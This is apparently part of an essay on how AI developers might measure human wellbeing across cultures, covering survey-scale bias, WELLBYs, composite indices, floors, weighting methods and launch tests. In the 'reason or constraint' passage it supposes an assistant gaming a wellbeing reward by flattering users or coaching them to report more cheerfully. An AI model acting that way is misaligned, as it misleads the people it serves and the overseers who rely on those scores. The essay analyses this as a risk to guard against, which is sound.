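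*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) asked judge models to choose the better of two answers. The models chose more accurately in European languages than in African ones, and the difference was larger for subjects related to culture. When the two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the English one. A company that let such a judge decide which language its assistant should answer in would get more answers in English, whatever its users preferred.

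*Jury Duty* (2026) compared ratings of culturally ambiguous images and found that the average rating from AI models matched the average US rating. None of these studies asked judges about wellbeing, but the Flourishing AI Benchmark does, and it relies on the same kind of judge. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* states that effects on other nations and regions are outside its scope.

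### A precedent for comparing countries

People were using life satisfaction to allocate money before AI developers considered doing so. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. If a course of therapy raises 100 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years, it produces 100 WELLBYs. The British Treasury has recommended valuing a WELLBY at about £13,000 when judging public policies. The Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, uses WELLBYs to compare charities that work in different countries.

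Adding up WELLBYs across countries assumes that the units are comparable. Defenders can reply that the errors may be small compared with the differences between programmes. Suppose therapy in Uganda costs $200 per WELLBY and a programme in Britain costs $5,000. Even if Ugandans' answers exaggerated their gains by a factor of two, the true cost of the therapy would be $400 per WELLBY, less than a tenth of the British figure. This defence fails when the costs are closer. If a programme in Ghana cost $300 per WELLBY and its participants didn't exaggerate their gains, the same error would wrongly rank the Ugandan programme above it.

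Defenders also point out that other methods have their own biases. Valuing benefits by what people would pay for them favours the rich, who can pay more. Counting only income or illness leaves out grief and loneliness. A donor who refuses to compare Uganda with Britain still has to send the money somewhere, and may rely on a guess that nobody can check. This is a strong argument for using WELLBYs as one source of evidence.

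Valuing the lives a policy saves raises a further difficulty because it requires a neutral point, the score at which life is neither good nor bad. If someone at 5 lives ten years longer, the gain is 50 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but only 30 if it is 2. If people in one country report scores a point lower than equally well-off people elsewhere, each extra year of life there counts for one WELLBY less. An evaluator who used national averages would then value saving their lives less because of how they answer surveys.

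The defence carries over to some uses of AI. A government choosing between an AI tutor and an AI health adviser may well find that one is many times more cost-effective than the other, and a moderate bias would then not change its decision. The defence doesn't carry over to training, because two replies to the same user cost almost the same, so no large difference in cost can outweigh an error in the score. Charity evaluators also compare a limited number of programmes, and a therapist in Uganda doesn't adjust every sentence to whatever raised earlier clients' survey answers, the way an assistant trained to maximise WELLBYs would.

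## What could replace one universal score?

Governments face a similar problem, because gross domestic product (GDP) describes a country with one number that leaves out much of what makes life good. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to find measures to report alongside it. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), recommended 31 indicators, including life satisfaction, loneliness, homicides, safe drinking water and income inequality, but did not combine them into one score.

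### A profile with no total

An AI developer could also report a separate score for each domain of wellbeing. If users became more satisfied but found less meaning in life, both changes would be visible, and nobody would have to decide how much of one makes up for the other. Each score would still have to be comparable across the people being studied. If the questions work differently in two countries, the score for each domain can have its own bias.

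The Expert Group admits that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, its dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. Comparisons between versions of an AI assistant would often produce the same kind of mixed result. If two versions were equally likely to win on each of six domains, and the domains were independent, one version would win on all six only about 3% of the time. Real domains tend to move together, so this would happen more often in practice, but many comparisons would still have no clear winner.

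An open comparison can help people who have time to discuss it, such as a board deciding which model to launch. Training compares far too many replies for people to discuss each one. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) also note in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* that when nobody supplies weights, the people who use the figures often apply ad hoc ones.

The Expert Group also wanted a few headline numbers but could not agree on any. Later in 2026, some people still favoured no headline number, while others wanted a few or a single index (UN, 2026). Bizikova and Adhikari report the same split among commentators. Some think only a single index can compete with GDP, while others fear that a single index would defeat the purpose of looking beyond GDP.

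### Averages that penalise imbalance

A developer who needs an overall score can choose one in which a good result in one domain compensates less for a bad result in another. One example is the geometric mean, which the UN's Human Development Index uses. Suppose one option gives a user 4 for health and 8 for friendship, and another gives her 6 for both. The table shows what happens to the two means if she reports friendship differently.

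| How she reports friendship | Option 1 | Option 2 | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | 6 and 6 | 5.66 and 6 |
| Two points too low | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 5 and 5 | 4.90 and 4.90 |
| Three points too low | 4, 5 | 6, 3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.47 and 4.24 |
| At half its true value | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 4 and 4.5 | 4 and 4.24 |

If her answers are accurate, the options tie on the arithmetic mean, and the balanced option scores higher on the geometric mean. That advantage disappears if she reports friendship two points too low, and reverses if she reports it three points too low. The balanced option still scores higher if she halves her answers for one domain, because halving multiplies every option's geometric mean by the same number. Stretching a scale therefore doesn't change the geometric mean's ranking, but shifting it can. The arithmetic mean has the opposite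 weakness, since the tie remains when she shifts her answers for a domain but breaks when she halves them.

Real answering habits usually both stretch or squeeze the scale and shift it. Someone who avoids extreme answers, for example, does both by raising low scores and lowering high ones. The geometric mean's resistance to stretching also applies only when choosing between options for the same person, or for people who use the scale the same way. If a user halves her scores in one of two domains, her total is about 29% lower than that of an equally well-off user who doesn't, so her gains count for less when the company adds up everyone's totals.

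*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of mean as a way to adjust how much a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. If health is 4 and friendship is 8, the arithmetic mean lets one extra point of friendship offset the loss of one point of health. For a small loss of health, the gain in friendship must be twice as large under the geometric mean and four times as large under the harmonic mean, a stricter average. At the extreme, the minimum counts only the worst domain, so gains elsewhere cannot offset a loss there.

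Some methods avoid both shifts and stretches by recording only which option is better in each domain, not by how much. As a result, they count a disaster the same as a slight loss. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on data for ten invented countries. Most methods ranked the countries similarly, but the ranks of countries that did well in some domains and badly in others varied with the method. The choice of method therefore matters most for people with one very serious problem.

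### A shared core with local additions

A single list of domains may leave out something that people in one place care about a great deal. The OECD's 2025 guidelines partly address this by recommending some questions to every country and letting each country choose and adapt others, on subjects like harmony and connection to nature. The Expert Group asks governments to tailor its dashboard to their own priorities by 2027.

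Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index is the best-known local measure. Its nine equally weighted domains include health, education and living standards, as well as community vitality, time use and cultural diversity. Researchers set a sufficient level for each of 33 indicators and classify a person as happy if she reaches it on indicators that make up at least 66% of the total weight. Brazil and Bhutan could compare their health results even if Brazil left out the indicator on Bhutanese etiquette.

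A shared core still has to mean the same thing everywhere. It may also draw attention away from the local questions, because whoever distributes money between countries will look at the questions that allow comparison. If the imaginary company trained its assistant on the core and only published the local results, the local questions would not affect what the assistant did. Including them in the reward would change that, but the totals for two countries would then measure different things. That is acceptable if each country has its own version of the assistant, but not if one budget or one model has to serve both.

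Local questions can also become part of the core, as the Māori question about how one's family is doing may do.

Some evidence suggests that a locally designed measure can be better for local purposes. During the pandemic, students and staff at Delft University of Technology helped to develop a wellbeing questionnaire and improve it over seven studies, with 20,311 participants in total. *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,719 people that compared this questionnaire with an internationally validated one and one made for a specific domain. The university's questionnaire did well, though van der Maden had worked on it. A measure that suits Delft also can't show whether people there are better off than people in Nairobi.

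### Floors

People who disagree about the best kind of life may still agree about some of the worst kinds. Laukkonen and colleagues connect this idea to negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing pain ahead of promoting higher goods, partly because pain is more immediate and universal than living well. An AI developer could adopt a rule that no gain in income or satisfaction justifies advice that leaves a user hungry, in danger or in untreated pain. Such a floor is non-compensatory, so nobody has to decide how much money makes up for hunger.

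The rule has to apply at the final step of the calculation. If a developer changes any health score below the floor to 0 and then takes an ordinary average, an option that scores 0 for health and 10 for income still ties with one that scores 5 for both. A geometric mean would score the first option 0, and a veto would reject it.

A floor also needs a line that marks the same condition for everyone. The OECD suggests reporting how many people answer 4 or below, which is useful for following one country over time, but the evidence doesn't support using that cut-off worldwide. Questions about specific events are more promising, such as whether someone went without food yesterday because she couldn't afford it. The question needs to include the reason because people who fast during Ramadan go hungry by choice. Even so, women may be more willing in some countries than in others to report violence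 by a partner in the past year, which is one of the measures on the Expert Group's dashboard.

If an AI system tries to minimise the number of people below a line, it will do best by helping those just below it and ignoring those furthest below. The Multidimensional Poverty Index partly fixes this problem by multiplying the share of people who are poor by the average extent of their deprivations, so helping a very poor family get clean water counts as progress even if the family remains poor. But da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that the index doesn't measure how far below each threshold a person is.

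Floors also give no guidance to people who are above them. Nadia's choice between Cairo and Dubai threatens neither her health nor her safety, and Laukkonen and colleagues worry that AI designed only to avoid risks will neglect human development. These are good reasons to combine floors with other aims, but not to drop them. Some floors should not be scores. The Expert Group argues that torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and that they require commitments and institutions that protect people's rights.

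### Who sets the weights

Combining indicators into a total requires weights, and equal weights are a choice too. The Expert Group calls them transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Statistical methods can produce weights from the data, but these don't measure how much each indicator matters. Principal component analysis, for example, gives large weights to indicators that vary together, and Da Silva Vieira and colleagues say that this reflects variation rather than importance.

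Another method, called benefit of the doubt, gives each country the weights that make its own score highest. Without limits on those weights, education could get a weight of zero for a country that kept girls out of school, even though the method sounds respectful of cultural differences.

Benjamin and colleagues instead estimate weights from people's choices. In their 2012 paper, about 4,600 American internet users chose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might somewhat improve their health for the next four years, while the other might make their family slightly happier. The researchers randomly varied the aspects of life and the size of the differences to estimate how much each aspect mattered. Happiness and life satisfaction had large weights, but so did family, security, freedom of choice, morality and meaning.

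The team later refined the method in the survey that included the grey circles. Participants rated aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between changes such as four more points for one aspect and five for another. In the first version of the results, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated that a point of life satisfaction was worth about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, and a point of one's children's health 67 times as much. In a revised version, based on 896 people, they conclude that participants valued family, money and health most.

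This method can correct for differences in how people use answer scales if it estimates weights separately for each person. Suppose a woman squeezes her health answers together so that each point stands for twice as large a change in her health. The same improvement then raises her score by half as many points, but she should be willing to give up twice as much for each point. Her weight for health doubles, so the weight multiplied by the change in points stays the same. The weights can't show whether she gains more than her neighbour, because her choices show only how she values one aspect of her life relative to another. The correction fails if the company pools everyone's choices and uses the average weights.

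The weights are most reliable for small changes. A healthy woman with little money might trade one point of health for three of financial security but refuse to trade thirty for ninety. Benjamin and colleagues show that if people prefer balance in this way, a fall in the index after a large change means the person is worse off, but a rise doesn't guarantee she is better off.

They also accept that people don't always choose in surveys as they would in life, but think relying on experts' opinions would be worse. A more practical problem for a global company is that both surveys used American participants, and the list of aspects in the first came only from English-language sources.

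Public deliberation lets people hear each other's reasons before they settle on weights. The Expert Group warns that the outcome of public consultations depends on how organisers frame the questions and whose voices they hear.

Multi-criteria mapping relies on interviews instead. Each participant gives each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, weights the criteria, and can exclude options that fail one of them. The results show a range for each group, so a developer can see where people disagree. The method is slow and hard to repeat across countries.

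### Acting only where reasonable weights agree

If people can't agree on weights, a developer could try a range of them and act only when every weighting in the range leads to the same decision. Ruan and colleagues include a similar check among their conditions for expanding the use of an AI system.

Suppose people in Cairo reasonably disagree about whether money should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, with relationships getting the rest. Nadia has four alternatives to her present life.

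| Alternative | Money | Relationships | Total if money has weight 0.3 | Total if money has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Dubai | +3 | −1 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Work fewer hours and see her father more | −1 | +3 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Work remotely for a foreign company | +1 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Take a second job in the evenings | +2 | −2 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Under this rule, the first three options are better than staying as she is, and the second job is worse than moving to Dubai or working remotely. The rule can't rank the first three against each other. Counting her present life as a fifth option, there are ten possible comparisons, and the rule settles five. If the weight on money could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the rule would settle only two, so whoever decides which weights are reasonable still has a great deal of power.

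Leaving the choice open may be right for Nadia, who can make it herself. A developer could also leave such pairs of replies out of the training data. But the model would still have to reply when she asked for advice, and its answer would then depend on the rest of its training, which might favor money or family.

### One person's change over time

An assistant could compare each user only with herself, as long as she uses the scale in the same way on both occasions.

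Researchers sometimes check this with a "then-test", which asks people to rate an earlier period again by their current standards. If a man rated his life 6 both last year and today, but now says last year deserved a 4, his standards have probably risen and his life may really have improved. The test relies on memory, though, and people like to believe they have made progress.

People often look for help when their lives are going badly, and many would recover without it. A rise in someone's score is therefore weak evidence that the assistant helped her. A company that asked for her score once a month would have twelve answers a year, far too few to learn which advice worked. It would have to pool her data with other people's, and the size of each person's change in score would matter again.

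Counting only whether each person's score went up or down would avoid that problem but create another. If nine users gain one point and one loses six, nine out of ten have improved, and the person who lost six points counts no more than someone who lost one. A floor for serious losses would help, but a measure of change would still treat a move from 2 to 3 like a move from 8 to 9. To help the most miserable people first, a government needs to know who they are, and it can't learn that from changes in scores alone.

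### Goals that users choose

Evaluators could judge an assistant by what its user wants, using goal attainment scaling, a method therapists have used since the 1960s. The patient and therapist agree on a goal and describe five possible outcomes in advance, from much worse than expected (−2) to much better (+2). For Nadia, the expected outcome (0) might be having dinner with her father twice a week while finishing an accounting course. She would choose what counts as success, so evaluators would not need a universal list of goods.

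A +1 for Nadia doesn't represent the same benefit as a +1 for someone who only wanted to tidy his desk. An assistant rewarded for the average result would also have a reason to encourage easy goals. The company could ask users to set goals without the assistant's help, but people often need help most when they are working out what they want.

A deeper worry is that this approach returns to preference satisfaction and its problems. People choose things that harm them, and a woman who has always eaten last may choose to keep doing so. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to choose the goals, but don't think developers must therefore satisfy every preference. That still leaves open what the assistant should do when a user's choice seems bad for her.

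John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suggests an answer. If a bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn a man stepping onto it, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. An assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. It can tell the woman who eats last that a clinic has found similar diets dangerous, or that she qualifies for a scholarship, without pretending that she has asked to change her life. It shouldn't hide the scholarship to keep her contented, nor should it quietly steer her towards it.

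Deferring to a user's stated goal may seem too weak to someone who thinks her upbringing has damaged her ability to choose. But stronger intervention requires the developer to know her interests better than she does, from a few conversations and often from another country. The case for deferring to her is strongest when she knows her alternatives, can change her mind and can refuse. If she can't refuse because her husband reads her messages, her stated goal is poor evidence of what she wants, and the assistant's first concern should be her safety. These conditions assume that information and freedom from coercion matter in every culture. Anyone who defers to users' choices needs an assumption like this, because otherwise a choice made under threat would count as much as any other.

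### When a community chooses

Letting communities choose goals respects traditions in which people make important decisions together, and it avoids treating every user as an isolated consumer. But some members may disagree with their community's choice. Suppose 60% of people in a town would give religion a weight of 0.5 and the other 40% would give it none. The average weight is 0.3, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

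Such disagreements may be common. In the American survey, Benjamin and colleagues found that preferences differed far more within demographic groups than between them. The groups were all American, and differences between cultures, such as those of Egypt and Sweden, may well be larger. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a person's priorities can be inferred from her group.

Many people also belong to several communities. A nurse who has moved from Lagos to Toronto may want advice about her career that suits Canada and advice about her mother that suits her Yoruba family. If the company assigns her to one culture, it will be wrong about part of her life. It could ask her which communities she belongs to, but she may not want to declare her religion or ethnicity, and in some countries doing so could be dangerous.

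Local norms can also be unjust. One of the cultural indicators in Bhutan's index concerns *driglam namzha*, a traditional code of dress and conduct. In 1989 the government made the code compulsory in public as part of a campaign for national unity. Over the next few years, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking Bhutanese fled or were expelled, many of them after losing their citizenship. An AI system that promoted the code as a local good in 1990 would have sided with the majority against a persecuted minority, though many people in Bhutan may value the code today.

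Defenders of local choice can still limit what a community may decide. The Expert Group lets countries add the divisions that matter to them, such as caste or religion, but includes gender for everyone because it finds that women generally fare worse than men in every society. A developer could similarly set a shared minimum and let communities choose additions and weights above it. It could also publish separate results for minorities and let individuals opt out privately. These limits aren't neutral, and a community that rejects equality between women and men will see them as an imposition. They still seem justified, because without them the developer would be helping to impose the community's norms on the women who live there.

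### A reason or a constraint

A developer could also stop trying to maximise wellbeing. It would train the assistant mainly to do what users ask, honestly and well, with wellbeing as one of several considerations, as in the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The developer could still measure wellbeing and treat a fall as a reason to stop. For example, it could cancel a launch if people in any country who tried the new model ended up 0.3 points less satisfied than those who kept the old one. Because training would not reward a rise in wellbeing, the model would have little incentive to teach users to speak more cheerfully about their lives.

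This works only if the trial can detect the harm. The effect of three weeks with a flattering assistant was small enough that a trial with a few dozen people per country would probably have missed it. Testing many models also makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by luck. Suppose each harmful model has a 10% chance of passing. If the company tests 20 such models and launches the first to pass, it has an 88% chance of launching one. The company would need to repeat the test with new users before launching a model that passed.

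Relying on a constraint also means giving up possible benefits. A rule that only forbids an assistant from making people lonelier seems too cautious if the assistant could make millions of lonely people less lonely. But developers can pursue that benefit without maximising wellbeing as a whole. They can offer help to people who say they are lonely and check whether those people see their friends more often.

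It is less clear how a model should weigh wellbeing against other reasons. There is no formula for how much a user's long-term health should count against her request for help working through the night. The model has to judge, and its judgement may reflect the cultures that produced most of its training data. A formula would not remove that problem, because somebody would have to choose the weights. Written principles at least let people in different countries examine and object to the model's decisions in particular cases.

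### A checklist for any proposed objective

Whether an objective is acceptable depends on what it will control. Developers should first decide how they will use it, then identify the comparison this use requires and the evidence that would support that comparison. They should also write down in advance which result would make them stop, because a bad result is easy to explain away after months of work.

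| Use | Comparison it needs | Evidence required | Result that should stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising one person by her own scores | Her answers at different times | She judges the same situation alike on both occasions | Her scores rise while the things she says she cares about get worse |
| Training one model on changes in many users' scores | The size of changes across groups | Equal improvements move answers by similar amounts in each group of the company's own users | One group's answers dominate the reward, or scores rise with no other sign of improvement |
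| Choosing between two models | Averages for similar users | Random assignment within each country, and follow-up of people who leave | The better model depends on which reasonable weights or questions the company uses |
| Helping the worst off first | Levels across people | Scalar invariance, plus vignettes or outside evidence to detect biases that all the questions share | Another reasonable question selects mostly different people |
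| Enforcing a floor | A line that marks the same condition for everyone | People understand and answer the question alike in each language | Independent checks find many people in serious trouble whom the measure places above the line |
| Serving goals that users choose | None, unless the company pools the results | Users know their alternatives and can change or drop a goal | Goals become easier, or users reject them once they learn of other options |
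| Blocking harmful launches | Users of the new model and similar users of the old one | The test catches models that the company already knows to be harmful | A harmful model passes, or a pass disappears when the company repeats the test |
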